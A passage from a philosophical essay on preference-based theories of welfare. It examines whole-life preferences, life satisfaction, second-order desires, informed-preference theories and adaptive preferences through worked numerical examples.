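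Parfit does not believe that the second life would be better for him, and he thinks he would probably prefer the first whichever life he had. Again, whatever finite weight this preference gets, the second life would have the higher total if it lasted long enough. Counting the preference every day doesn't work well either, because if it subtracted more than 1 a day, each day of the second life would have a negative total, although Parfit stipulates that every day in it is worth living.

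It is reasonable to doubt that the shorter life is better, because we may not be able to imagine 50,000 years of small pleasures well enough to trust our judgement about them. But if a man would prefer the shorter life either way, a preference utilitarian must still explain why the sum of his smaller preferences should outweigh his own view of what is good for him.

### Why the whole-life preference should prevail

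Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer ask why a preference about one's whole life should take priority over all the others. Having a wider subject is not a convincing reason by itself. A preference about the next decade also has a wider subject than one about this afternoon, but the person may care more about this afternoon.

Parfit's better answer is that we can ignore your desires for each morning's injection because you already considered them when you formed your preference about being an addict. Counting them again would be like counting Ana's wish to pass an exam in addition to her wish to be a doctor. If this is right, leaving out local preferences prevents double counting, whatever their content.

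But only some preferences about a whole life take everything else into account. Suppose Hugo has a preference, with a strength of 8, to go his whole life without borrowing money. His heating has broken, and he can repair it only by taking out a loan. After thinking about the cold, the interest and his pride in never having been in debt, he decides that he would rather borrow. He now has two preferences about his whole life. He wants never to borrow, and he prefers the life with the loan to the life without it.

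Parfit's reason for ignoring local desires applies only to Hugo's preference between the two lives. When Hugo compared them, he considered how much he would want to be warm each evening. When he first formed his wish never to borrow, he may not have thought about broken heating. So we can't ignore his desire to be warm on the ground that he already took it into account when he formed that wish.

The second preference is part of Hugo's overall ranking, so it needs no extra weight. If the theorist gives the first extra weight because it is about his whole life, she favours a class of preferences without a reason that Hugo could accept, and may overrule the comparison he has just made. She has not explained why a preference's breadth should matter. She isn't appealing to objective value, since she would give the same weight to a wish to spend one's whole life counting blades of grass.

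### When the ranking depends on the life

The drug case is simpler than many real choices because you would prefer not to be an addict whether or not you became one. Parfit also considers choices where a person's preference depends on what the person does. In his example, someone can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and will be glad of the choice either way. If we judged by the person's actual preferences after the choice, whichever evening the person chose would count as the better one.

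Parfit includes the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and compares their strengths. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home to read, reading gives him the better evening. This comparison could also apply to careers. Suppose that if Ana became a doctor, she would prefer being a doctor with a strength of 8, and if she became a lawyer, she would prefer being a lawyer with a strength of 3. Both preferences are about her working life as a whole, so giving priority to whole-life preferences doesn't help us choose between them, and we have to compare how strongly she would hold them.

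### Those who have no whole-life preferences

A dog may want its paw to stop hurting without having any preference about its life as a whole. If only whole-life preferences counted, the pain would not be bad for the dog. The same is true of a newborn baby. This is a serious objection to a theory of welfare that counts only whole-life preferences, especially for preference utilitarians, many of whom want to give animals' preferences equal consideration.

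Suppose we count local preferences only for beings that have no whole-life ones. When a child forms her first, faint wish about her life as a whole, her preferences for the things she enjoys each day would stop counting, even though she wants those things as much as before.

Giving whole-life preferences extra weight would cause a different problem between adults. Suppose Emily has planned her life in detail and Faruk takes each day as it comes. She wants a job because it fits her plan, and he wants it because he would enjoy the work. Each wants it with a strength of 4. If whole-life preferences have a weight of 10, her claim counts for 40 and his for 4. Faruk could fairly complain that this penalises him for not thinking about his life the way Emily does.

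A preference utilitarian can avoid this by using a person's ranking of lives only to decide what would be better for that person. She would still need a common scale for comparing Emily with Faruk, but that scale doesn't have to favour people who make plans. If a dog has no ranking of lives, she can work out what is good for it from its preferences about its present situation.

### Life satisfaction

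Social scientists often measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant discusses the theory that a person's well-being consists in this judgement. Philosophers usually treat the theory as an alternative to desire theories, but Plant argues that it gives the same verdicts as Parfit's global desire theory and may be the same theory.

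Plant thinks the only good reason to accept the life-satisfaction theory is "subjectivism", the view that you decide what makes your life go well. He describes an artist who is poor, miserable and continually rejected, but who judges that her life goes better than it would if she gave up painting and became an accountant. A hedonist has to disagree with her if accountancy would make her happier. Plant classifies hedonism as objectivist because on that view happiness is good for her whatever she thinks about its importance.

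Plant says the same of most desire theories. In the drug case, a summative theory counts each morning's injection as a benefit even if you deny that it improves your life. You have the desire, but you didn't decide that satisfying it would be good for you. Only a global theory makes the answer depend on your own view of your life. If Plant is right, a theorist who gives your aversion a weight of 1,100 doesn't make the sum subjectivist either, because you didn't choose the weight.

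The two theories may not always agree. Parfit describes an exile who badly wanted to be a successful parent. Unknown to him, his children's lives go wrong because of mistakes he made in raising them. His preference about his own life is frustrated, so on Parfit's theory his life is worse. But if asked how satisfied he is with his life, he may give the same answer as before. To make the theories agree, we would have to use the judgement he would make if he knew about his children, which is not his actual satisfaction.

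People's judgements of their lives can also change. Plant imagines a man who partied hard as a student and was happy and satisfied with his life at the time. In old age he becomes rather puritanical and concludes that his life was going badly in those years. Plant thinks part of subjectivism's appeal is that it lets the man revise his view. But suppose he rated those years 9 at age 20 and rates them 3 at age 70. Anyone who wants to know how good they were for him has to decide which judgement to use or how to combine them, and he hasn't made that decision himself.

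*Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (Plant 2020), another version of the paper, reports a related suggestion by Roger Crisp. A person might say that her well-being consists in happiness, not in whatever she thinks it consists in. The life-satisfaction theory would then apply to her even though she rejects it. Plant doesn't find this inconsistent. Subjectivists and hedonists can agree that happiness makes her life go well, but disagree about whether her judgement is the reason. Still, it means that people can decide what is good for them under a theory without deciding whether that theory is true.

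Plant ends by rejecting subjectivism. He thinks the usual objections to it fail but more serious ones succeed, and that we should be ready to accept an objectivist theory instead. He does not argue for a particular one, though he is sympathetic to hedonism. His objections target the idea that you decide what makes your life go well. This could cause trouble because, if Carla's judgement settles how well off she is, she could move from 5 to 10 just by lowering her standards. A preference theory is less vulnerable to this problem. If Carla still prefers a life in Lisbon to the one she has, lowering her standards does not satisfy that preference. But if she changed her preferences too, a preference theorist would also have to say whether she had become better off.

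### Preferences about preferences

Ana's wish that she didn't want a drink in the evening is a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. Harry Frankfurt used such attitudes to explain what makes a desire a person's own. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) describes his account as requiring that the person want to have the desire and want it to lead her to act. She must also be satisfied with this higher-order desire, in the sense that she has no still higher-order aversion to it. So Ana's desire to practise medicine is her own if she wants it to guide what she does and isn't averse to wanting this, while her craving for a drink isn't her own because she wishes she didn't have it.

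Philosophers have used accounts of this kind to explain autonomy, or what it is to value something. A theory of welfare must also specify which desires count for more. Richard Kraut mentions the possibility of giving second-order desires special weight, but this could mean giving extra weight either to the desires a person endorses or to the endorsement itself.

Suppose Carla and Emily have equally strong desires to play pinball. Carla also likes being someone who loves pinball, so she endorses her desire, whereas Emily has never thought about hers. If endorsement doubled the weight of a desire, Carla would gain twice as much as Emily from a game. But Carla's second-order preference is for having the desire, so it is satisfied whether or not she plays. If we count that preference separately, at its own strength, we have no further reason to double the value of her game.

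We could instead give extra weight to Ana's wish about her craving. To do so, we need to know whether she wants not to have the craving at all or only wants it not to make her drink. Suppose the craving has a strength of 5 and the wish has a strength of 3, and that we ignore everything else she wants.

| What happens | If she wants not to have the craving | If she wants the craving not to make her drink |
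|---|---|---|
| She has the craving and drinks | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| She has the craving and doesn't drink | −5 − 3 = −8 | −5 + 3 = −2 |
| She no longer has the craving | 3 | 3 |

If she wants not to have the craving, refusing the drink doesn't satisfy that wish. Giving the wish more weight makes it more important to cure her, but gives no further reason to keep the drink from her. Only a wish not to act on the craving counts in favour of abstaining while she still has the craving. If we give that second wish a weight of w, drinking scores 5 − 3w and abstaining scores −5 + 3w, so abstaining scores higher when w is above 5/3.

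Whether we should use such a weight depends on what Ana prefers overall. If she would rather abstain, the figures of 5 and 3 don't reflect how much she wants each thing, and we should correct them. If she regrets the craving but would still rather drink tonight, using the weight would override that preference. The fact that her wish is about one of her own desires isn't a reason to give it extra weight in either case.

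### Ignoring desires we would rather not have

Parfit considers and rejects a revision on which unwanted desires do not count. This revision would explain the drug case, because you would prefer not to have the desire that wakes you each morning. But someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and she would also prefer not to have this desire, since she would not have it if she didn't dislike her state. If unwanted desires didn't count, it could not be bad for her to be in pain.

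On Parfit's view, it is hard to separate wanting to be rid of the pain from wanting to be rid of the desire for it to stop, so one can't easily reply that she wants only the first. As Heathwood explains, Parfit thinks an experience is painful because the person doesn't want it while she is having it, which means that removing the desire removes the pain. Parfit notes that people who take certain drugs say the quality of their sensations hasn't changed but they no longer dislike them, and that we would regard such drugs as effective painkillers.

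A more promising reply is that people have different reasons for not wanting a desire. You might object to the desire for the drug even if it did no other harm, because you don't want to be an addict. Someone in pain objects to her desire because of how it feels to have it frustrated. But this reply doesn't justify a general rule about unwanted desires. If Ana's wish not to want a drink is only a means to getting her studying done, it has no weight of its own, so it gives us no reason to ignore the craving.

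### Watson's objection and the regress

Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that second-order desires are just more desires. If Ana has a craving and wishes she didn't, her wish adds another desire to the conflict but doesn't explain why either desire should have authority over the other.

Some second-order preferences also seem to have little authority. Suppose Jonas grew up in a family that thought dancing was shameful. He loves dancing but wishes he didn't. When he imagines his life with and without dancing, he would rather keep dancing and put up with some shame. If we give his wish extra weight because it is second-order, we let it override his own comparison of the two lives.

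Frankfurt could say that Jonas's wish has authority only if Jonas endorses it. But if this third-order endorsement has authority only because he endorses it too, we need a fourth-order endorsement, and so on. This is the regress objection to explaining autonomy by second-order desires. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of response. In "structural" theories, such as those of Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, autonomy depends on how a person's attitudes fit together. In "procedural" theories, such as those of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, it depends on how the person came to have or accept those attitudes.

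Frankfurt's requirement that a person be satisfied with her higher-order desire stops the regress, because she only has to lack a further aversion to that desire. But she could lack one because she has never thought about it. Jonas may have no third-order attitude to his shame, and this hardly shows that the shame should decide how he lives. A procedural theorist might say that his upbringing disqualifies the shame. If Jonas objects to that influence, his own preferences support ignoring the shame. If he doesn't, the theorist needs another reason why the shame's history makes satisfying it less good for him.

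These accounts may still succeed as theories of autonomy. A desire can be more truly Ana's own without its satisfaction doing her more good. A preference utilitarian who thinks that satisfying such a desire does Ana more good has to argue for that separately, and if the argument is that autonomy is good for Ana whether or not she cares about it, it relies on objective value.

### Letting people decide how to combine their preferences

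A person might also have preferences about how her other preferences should be combined. Ana might want her career to count for more than her evenings, or prefer steady improvement to the highest total. Fehige and Wessels use the name "aggregative autonomy" for the idea that such preferences should determine how the others are combined. On this proposal, a preference of Ana's would get extra weight only if she wanted it to.

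Frugé, in *Aggregating Personal Value*, defends a similar view about well-being in general, arguing that the right way to combine the goods in your life depends on which way of combining them you value. Most philosophers assume that these goods combine in the same way for everyone. Some add them up. Michael Slote gives more weight to goods in the prime of life, while Frances Kamm and Joshua Glasgow hold that a decline makes a life worse in itself.

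Suppose one life has three parts worth 2, 4 and 6, and another has three parts worth 7, 5 and 1. The totals are 12 and 13, so the second life is better for Ben, who only cares about having as much good as possible. Ana cares about improvement. If we represent this by adding half the change from the first part to the last to each total, the first life scores 12 + 2 = 14 for her and the second scores 13 − 3 = 10. On Frugé's view, the same life can differ in value for Ana and Ben even though each part is worth the same for both of them.

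Frugé's main argument is that if something can't be good for a person unless it connects with what she cares about, as internalism holds, then the way her goods combine should connect with what she cares about too. He also points out that good and bad don't combine automatically. If your coffee is delicious but burns your tongue, you might gain 7 from the taste and lose 5 from the burn. He thinks that neither attitude alone explains why the result is 2, so you must also have an attitude to how they combine. But a preference theorist could instead ask whether you would choose the coffee with the burn over having neither. That preference would show how the taste and the burn compare, without a separate attitude to how they combine.

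Fehige and Wessels doubt that aggregative autonomy privileges preferences by their content, even though it gives a special role to preferences about how to combine other preferences. One reason to agree is that Ana's preferences would be weighted however she wanted, even if she wanted her whims to count double. A preference about how to combine the others also settles something they leave open, whereas Hugo's wish never to borrow competes with his wish to be warm.

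A critic can repeat Watson's objection and say that Ana's preference for improvement is just one more preference to add to the total. In one of his three replies, Frugé imagines a life that is worth 100,000 if we add up its parts and 105,000 if the person values improvement. He finds it incredible that one attitude, on a par with wanting a career or an ice cream, could contribute the extra 5,000 by itself. But this assumes that we count the attitude only once. If someone has it for 40 years, it only needs to contribute about 0.34 a day.

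His second reply is a paradox. Suppose someone wants every part of his life to be equally good, and he gets this. If satisfying the preference adds 2 to the value of the present, his life is no longer even. The preference is then frustrated, so the 2 disappears, and his life is even again. The critic could avoid this by saying that the person wants evenness in everything except the satisfaction of this preference. This interpretation is plausible, since he is unlikely to mind that getting what he wanted has made things slightly better.

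The third reply concerns animals. Frugé thinks some animals, perhaps including lobsters, can't care about how their goods and harms combine. They would have good and bad moments but no overall well-being, so death would be neither good nor bad for them. He sees this as an advantage of his view, but a preference utilitarian is likely to see it as a problem because she needs to include a lobster's pain in the social total. She could add each painful moment to that total directly, but then she would be combining the moments by a rule that doesn't come from the lobster.

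A modified version of the proposal would add up a creature's goods unless the creature cared about some other way of combining them. Frugé rejects this as ad hoc. But all preference utilitarians combine preferences using some rule that people haven't chosen, so adding goods by default seems no worse than the rule they use to add up different people's welfare.

Aggregative autonomy must also apply only within a single life, because nobody should be able to strengthen a claim against others by giving their own preferences extra weight. Suppose Ana and Ben each want a career and a circle of friends, and each of these preferences has a strength of 10. Ana asks that her career count tenfold. If we apply her weight when choosing whose career to support, she wins by 100 to 10, even though she and Ben want their careers equally strongly.

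If Ana would readily give up her friends for her career, she wants the career more, and it was a mistake to assign both preferences a strength of 10. If she is indifferent between them, the tenfold weight implies that the career is much better for her even though she doesn't care which she gets. So her preference about weights is either redundant or in conflict with her own ranking, unless that ranking is incomplete. Suppose she can't decide between two very different lives but is sure that, in such cases, she wants the one that improves over time. Her preference about how to combine the parts of a life would then add information that her other preferences don't contain.

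It may not do so for long, since people change their minds about this too. At 25 Ana may want her early years to count most, but at 65 she may want her later years to count most. Frugé suggests that what counts at a given time depends on the whole pattern of her attitudes up to then, seen from her present point of view. He adds that she needn't value this way of combining past and present attitudes, because requiring that would start another regress.

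## What a person would want if fully informed

People also change their minds when they learn something. Ana may want to practise medicine because she pictures grateful patients, without knowing what a run of night shifts would do to her. Perhaps her more fundamental preferences are the ones she would have if she knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts and reasoned well. Philosophers call these informed preferences.

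A preference utilitarian could weight people's existing preferences, giving a weight of 1 to those they would keep if fully informed and 0 to the rest. Or she could count whatever people would want if fully informed, including things they don't want now. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines having no desire for pineapple, although he would love the taste if he tried it. His present desire has a strength of 0, so no weight can make it count, and only the second approach can make the pineapple good for him. Most theories of informed preference take the second approach.

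### Sidgwick, Brandt and Harsanyi

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered, but did not finally accept, the idea that a person's good is what he would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The forecast must be emotional because someone could memorise the rota for a hospital ward and still have no idea how the tenth night shift feels. Sidgwick's discussion later inspired Rawls, who held that a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. But Rawls describes this as the plan that would best realise the person's "more fundamental desires". The person therefore uses information to work out how to satisfy his fundamental desires, but Rawls's formula doesn't specify what makes them fundamental.

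In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a person's rational desires are those that would survive or result from "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at suitable moments. This test doesn't require anyone to judge which desires are good, because it depends only on how the facts affect them. However, learning facts can remove a desire without correcting a mistake. For example, a man who loses his taste for oysters after reading about how they live may have been right all along about what eating them was like.

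Harsanyi distinguishes a person's "manifest" preferences, which his behaviour reveals, from his "true" preferences. Fumagalli (2025) reports in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that the true preferences are those he would have with all the relevant factual information and in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi also requires careful reasoning, and would exclude malicious preferences even if they met these conditions. Harsanyi's definition covers some errors that more facts wouldn't fix. When Jonas wanted to shout at the driver who cut in front of him, he knew what had happened, but he was too angry to think about anything else.

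The phrase "most conducive to rational choice" could mean a state in which Jonas can attend to all his options. We can identify such a state without knowing what is good for him. But if the phrase means the state in which he would choose what is good for him, we need to know what that is before we can apply the test.

### The cherry pie

Heathwood describes a man who craves a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so we can't dismiss his desire as a preference for a means to something else. The usual response is that he wouldn't want the pie if he knew how it would affect him.

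Heathwood shows that a theory of actual preferences can also explain why a man shouldn't eat a pie that would make him sick. Suppose his desire for the pie has a strength of 8, his desire not to feel sick has a strength of 20, and his desire to go hiking tomorrow has a strength of 5. Eating the pie scores 8 − 20 − 5 = −17, and leaving it scores −8 + 20 + 5 = 17. On this theory, the pie is good in itself for him, but his life will go worse if he eats it.

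The pie seems good for him in itself, even though it makes him ill. Suppose his sister has the same allergy and also wants to feel well and go hiking, but has no desire for pie. She becomes just as ill after drinking water that contains cherry juice. She scores −25 and he scores −17, which seems right because he at least got to eat the pie. If we gave his desire no weight because he was ignorant, we would have to say they did equally badly.

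Learning about his allergy also needn't stop a man from wanting the pie. The taste may attract him as much as before, even though he now prefers not to eat it. Heathwood counts it as an advantage of his account that it doesn't depend on the guess that an informed person would lose all desire for the pie.

Heathwood gives the same answer about a man who drinks from a river he doesn't know is polluted. To judge whether quenching his thirst was good in itself, Heathwood asks us to compare the man's life with and without the drink, only up to the moment before the illness begins. Up to then, the life in which he has had his drink is better than the one in which his throat is parched. Such cases can also arise when the person has all the facts. Someone who knows he needs dental treatment may still avoid the dentist, and satisfying his desire to avoid the drill makes his life worse because it leads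 to toothache and to meals he can't eat.

### Caviar and the ideal adviser

Griffin points out that informed preferences may be for things that the actual person couldn't enjoy. Someone might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him before he has acquired the taste doesn't benefit him. A theory that counts what he would want for himself if informed implies that it does. The theory also conflicts with internalism, because the caviar doesn't appeal to him as he is now.

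Peter Railton's version avoids this by asking what a person's informed self would want for his actual self. Griffin's informed self may want caviar for himself but not for the actual Griffin, or he may recommend that the actual Griffin train his palate first. Railton's version also helps explain why information is valuable to people who lack it. A Faruk who knew every street in Lisbon would have no use for a map, but he would want the actual Faruk, who is lost there, to have one.

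However, Heathwood observes that an adviser may not wish the person well. Having more information doesn't guarantee sympathy for people who have less. Griffin's informed self might find the actual Griffin's ignorance and poor taste pathetic. He might think that if he were ever that uncultivated, someone should shoot him or, less drastically, serve him the caviar anyway.

Richard Arneson considers requiring the adviser to be benevolent, so that his sole aim is to advance the well-being of the person he advises. Heathwood objects that this looks viciously circular. To find out what is good for Griffin, we have to ask what the adviser wants for him. But the adviser wants whatever is good for Griffin, so he can't answer until he knows what that is.

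We could try to remove the circularity by telling the adviser to satisfy Griffin's actual basic preferences as far as possible. He could do this, but he would only be using his knowledge to find means to Griffin's ends, and his own preferences would no longer determine what is good for anyone. We could instead tell him that he is about to forget everything and become the actual Griffin, hoping that he will then advise out of self-interest rather than benevolence. But an adviser who would rather be dead than uncultivated holds that view about his own life, so expecting to become Griffin wouldn't change his advice.

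### The man who counts grass

Full information might not change the preference of Rawls's grass-counter. He may not have considered how it feels to solve a hard problem, what his friends think of him, or how he will feel about the grass in 20 years. If he came to appreciate all of this and still preferred to count grass, his preference would pass Sidgwick's test and Harsanyi's, and an adviser who shared his enthusiasm would tell him to continue.

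The theorist can't add "counting grass is not worth doing" to the list. Heathwood defines the informed-desire theory in terms of non-evaluative facts, which keeps objective value out of it. Fumagalli cites a related criticism by Alexander Sarch that the theory becomes unilluminating if an informed person must know the true theory of welfare.

So a preference utilitarian who counts informed preferences may have to accept that counting grass is good for this man, just as a theorist who counts actual preferences must.

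### How much information is enough?

It isn't clear that anyone could be fully informed in Sidgwick's sense. In earlier work, Sobel asked how one person could have an accurate impression of all her possible first kisses. After experiencing one, she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. The same difficulty affects larger choices. Ana can't know from the inside both what it is like to have been a doctor for 40 years and to have had no career. Don Loeb adds that a fully informed counterpart would be so unlike the actual person that it is hard to see why the counterpart's wants should matter to that person's good.

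Fumagalli responds by separating "ideal" preferences, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from "informed" ones, which a person can form with accurate information and considered judgement about her options. He thinks only informed preferences give a defensible theory of welfare, and he allows the amount of information required to vary with the person and the choice. This makes the theory more usable, but someone has to decide how much Ana should know before her preference for medicine counts. If we kept adding facts until she gave the answer we wanted, we would be relying on our own view of what is good for her.

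The economist Douglas Bernheim offers a stricter rule, which Fumagalli discusses. A person makes a mistake only if she relies on a description of her options that conflicts with the information available to her, and would choose differently without that misdescription. Suppose Emily buys a house because she thinks its garden faces south, although the plan in her hand shows that it faces north. If she would have bought another house had she read the plan correctly, she has made a mistake. We can say this without judging which garden is better. But when a person's choices vary with how someone presents the options, and she has made no demonstrable mistake, Bernheim leaves it indeterminate which option is better for her.

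### Enoch's objection

All these versions correct people's preferences in some way. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that subjectivists, who hold that a person's desires make things good for her, have no good reason to do this. As Sobel sets it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A subjectivist who counts informed desires instead of actual ones needs a reason for the change.
2. The natural reason to improve the conditions of a procedure is that this helps it to track a truth that doesn't depend on the procedure. We charge the battery of a watch because it is a certain time whatever the watch shows.
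3. According to subjectivists, a person's desires determine what is good for her, so there is no independent truth about her good for them to track.
4. The natural reason is therefore unavailable. If the reading on a watch made it a certain time, whatever the watch showed would be right, even with a flat battery.
5. The other reasons that subjectivists have offered don't work either.
6. So the correction is ad hoc.

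Much of the argument depends on its fifth step. A subjectivist might say that counting informed desires gives more plausible verdicts about what is good for people. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that we could invent many theories with plausible verdicts, and that a theory needs further support. The subjectivist might also point out that people who are unsure whether they want something ordinarily try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answers that they do this because they implicitly believe in values that exist independently of their desires, even if that belief is false.

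He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat subjectivists who admit that they are revising our ordinary ideas about value. They can keep the practice of informing ourselves and drop the belief in independent values that goes with it. Sobel notes that Brandt, Railton and Bernard Williams all offered their theories in this spirit. A preference utilitarian can do the same, since she doesn't need to claim that everyone already believes her theory.

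Sobel also doubts that subjectivists chose full information to get the answers they wanted, because it is notoriously hard to know what a fully informed person would want. This isn't very reassuring, because a theorist can easily project her own opinions onto a test whose results nobody can check, as the hopes about the grass-counter suggest.

### Sobel's reply

Sobel's main reply is that there is an independent truth to track, but it is about what the options are like, not about their value. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, make sure that she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They could run the test without knowing which flavour was which. These precautions make sense even to someone who doesn't believe that one flavour is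 best for her independently of her tastes.

On this view, someone who wants a thing because he has a false picture of it wants the thing as he imagines it, not as it is. Sobel doesn't deny that he has the desire, but an informed desire is more genuinely for its object. This is a feature of the desire itself, whatever its object, so the proposal respects content neutrality. It would correct false pictures of poetry and pinball in the same way.

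Enoch thinks subjectivists should start from actual desires, because they want to connect a person's good with the person as she is. Sobel answers that informed desires needn't be alien to her. For example, we ask locals which restaurants are good, and we don't regard the desires their advice gives us as someone else's. Actual desires can be more alien, as when an addict wishes he were rid of a craving. Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again objects to philosophers who let only some of our responses determine what is valuable.

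Sobel's reply justifies less than most theories of informed preference require. It gives a reason why a person should have an accurate impression of her options, but no reason why she must be calm or why we should ignore a desire that would disappear only because she had dwelt on some unpleasant fact for months. Sobel mentions that a theorist could instead argue that a person who forms her desires in light of all the facts is closer to ideally rational. But he sets this argument aside, and it would raise the question of why a more rational person's desires should determine what is good for a less rational one.

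### Wanting one's own preferences corrected

A different reply is that the correction comes from the person herself. Bernard Williams held that anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in being factually informed. If so, we respect Ana's own preferences when we ask what she would want if she knew more.

This is a good reply for people who want their preferences corrected. If Ana says she wants to be a doctor only if she would still want it after seeing what the work is like, we should treat her preference as conditional. But some people don't want to know more. Carla may love cheap wine and suspect that a course in wine tasting would ruin it for her. If she is right, her informed preference is for wine she can't afford, and she doesn't want to have that preference. We can't justify counting it by saying that she wants her preferences corrected.

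Connie Rosati's theory requires the person's consent to the correction. As Sobel describes it, we look to the desires a person would have under conditions she finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. This would let Carla refuse the wine course and Ana demand a month on the wards. But being "sober and aware" is itself a condition that the person may not have chosen, so some need for justification remains.

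### Corrections to means and corrections to ends

Information can correct a belief about how to get something, or it can change what a person wants for its own sake. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix petrol with tonic because he thinks it is gin. If we tell him it is petrol, he no longer wants to drink it, but he wants gin as much as before.

Enoch's argument doesn't apply to this kind of correction. The man's preference for drinking from the bottle was derivative, so it had no weight, and correcting it removes nothing from the sum. The correction only changes our prediction of which act will satisfy his preference for gin. That prediction does track an independent truth, since the bottle contains petrol whatever he wants.

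Donald Hubin has proposed counting only actual intrinsic desires, along with whatever really promotes them. Enoch seems to disagree, replying that this restriction needs a rationale just as much as idealisation does. But a preference utilitarian already has a rationale, which is to avoid counting the same want twice.

The argument threatens corrections of basic preferences more, though many apparent examples of these are actually about means. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. If she wants a happy marriage and thinks this would be one, she is wrong about a means or about what the marriage would be like. The ice-cream test can be read the same way, as Sobel acknowledges, because the taster may have wanted a flavour she would enjoy all along. Hubin thinks that if someone is disappointed when he gets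 what he thought he wanted, this is a sign that he never intrinsically desired it.

To find a real change of ends, we can ask whether the person was wrong about the thing she wanted. Suppose Grace wants to live on a Scottish island because she imagines it as silent, and then learns that the wind never stops. She would say that the island isn't what she wanted. Hugo, by contrast, collects qualifications for their own sake, and knows exactly what a certificate is and what it is like to earn one. Suppose that if he read 50 biographies of explorers, he would lose interest in certificates and want to travel. The books would change his interests without correcting any mistake in his picture of certificates.

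Sobel's reply covers Grace, because she wanted an island that doesn't exist. It is much less clear that it covers Hugo, and in his case Enoch's objection seems right. If Hugo never reads the books and goes on to earn another certificate, he gets something he wants and correctly understands. A theorist who says this does him no good, because a better-read Hugo wouldn't care, is favouring one set of basic preferences over another without a reason that the actual Hugo has supplied.

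### Doing without informed preferences

Some subjectivists conclude that only actual preferences should count. Murphy (1999) defends a theory that never excludes an actual desire on the grounds that the person would lack it in some hypothetical situation. Eden Lin takes the same side in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019). Dale Dorsey argues instead that subjectivism itself requires idealising people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

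Heathwood's treatment of the pie removes one reason for idealising. He removes another by requiring that a person still want a thing when he gets it. Sidgwick had worried about desires whose objects turn to "dust and ashes in the eating". If someone longs for fame but stops caring about it the day he becomes famous, then on Heathwood's theory the fame hasn't satisfied his desire, because the desire is gone by then, so we don't need to ask what he would have wanted if he had known how he would feel.

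The pineapple can be good for Sobel on this view too. He doesn't want it now, but when he tastes it he will want the taste he is having, and that will be an actual preference. Caviar does Griffin no good while he dislikes it, but it will if he acquires the taste. This explanation assumes that people benefit from acquiring desires and then satisfying them, which antifrustrationists such as Fehige deny. They have to explain the appeal of the pineapple differently, perhaps by saying that Sobel already wants to eat things he enjoys.

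The remaining case is one like Grace's in which the person never discovers the truth. Suppose she buys the island, falls ill before she can visit it, and dies still wanting to own it for its own sake. If she wanted a silent island, her desire was frustrated, and a theory of actual preferences can account for that. If she wanted that particular island whatever it was like, she got what she wanted. To tell which, we need to know how Grace thought of the island, which may be hard to establish, but we don't need to know what she would have wanted if fully informed.

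### Adaptive preferences

People sometimes come to prefer what they have because they have no chance of anything better. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences, and critics often use them against preference theories. If a woman has learned from poverty not to want schooling, a theory that counts her actual preferences seems to imply that she loses nothing by going without it.

Defenders of informed preferences may reply that she would want to read if she knew what reading was like. Martha Nussbaum objects that such theories rely on unstated values. On her view, a theorist who is confident that an informed woman would want literacy has already assumed that literacy is worth having. Fehige and Wessels answer that the theorist needn't assume this, because literacy serves the woman's other desires.

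Their answer treats literacy as a means to things a person already wants. Suppose Leila has no wish to read, but has a preference of strength 10 for her children to recover when they are ill, and one of strength 6 for keeping her own earnings. Being able to read labels and contracts would raise her children's chance of recovery from 80 to 90 per cent and her chance of keeping her earnings from 50 to 80 per cent. By the formula for the strength of a preference for a means, literacy is worth (0.1 × 10) + (0.3 × 6) = 2.8 to her. If she would prefer to avoid the evenings of study with a strength of 1, she still gains 1.8 by learning. This result does not depend on judging reading better than other pastimes or on changing what Leila wants for its own sake.

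But people can also adapt their ends. Suppose Leila has learned not to care who keeps her earnings. The second term disappears, so literacy has a benefit of 1 and a burden of 1, and she gains nothing from it overall. More information wouldn't change this if she already understands what reading could do for her. If a theorist still insists, without evidence, that the informed Leila would want to keep her earnings, Nussbaum's charge seems fair.

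A preference may deserve weight even if it has adapted to a person's circumstances. A man who loses his sight may stop wanting to paint and come to care deeply about music. His new preference is a response to a loss, but he knows much more about living without sight than the people who pity him. If better-informed preferences have more authority, his have more authority than theirs.

The paper *Worlds, Capabilities and Well-Being* tries to explain what is wrong with Leila's situation without an objective account of value. It counts the satisfaction of a person's actual preferences and also her ability to satisfy preferences she could easily have had. Maya, like Leila, wants to stay at home with a strength of 6, and does so. If Maya had wanted to study or open a shop, she could have done that, but Leila could not have. On the paper's account, Maya is therefore better off, even though the ordinary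 sum gives each of them 6.

This identifies a real difference between the two women, and it doesn't depend on whether studying is better than staying at home. It is harder to see why the difference should matter to Leila's welfare on a preference theory. If she wants to have choices, we can count that want. If she changes her mind next year, her lack of options will then frustrate a preference she actually has. But if she never has either preference, the options she lacks would serve only preferences she could have had, and internalism gives no reason to think that missing them is bad for her.

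## Needs and urgency when different people's preferences conflict

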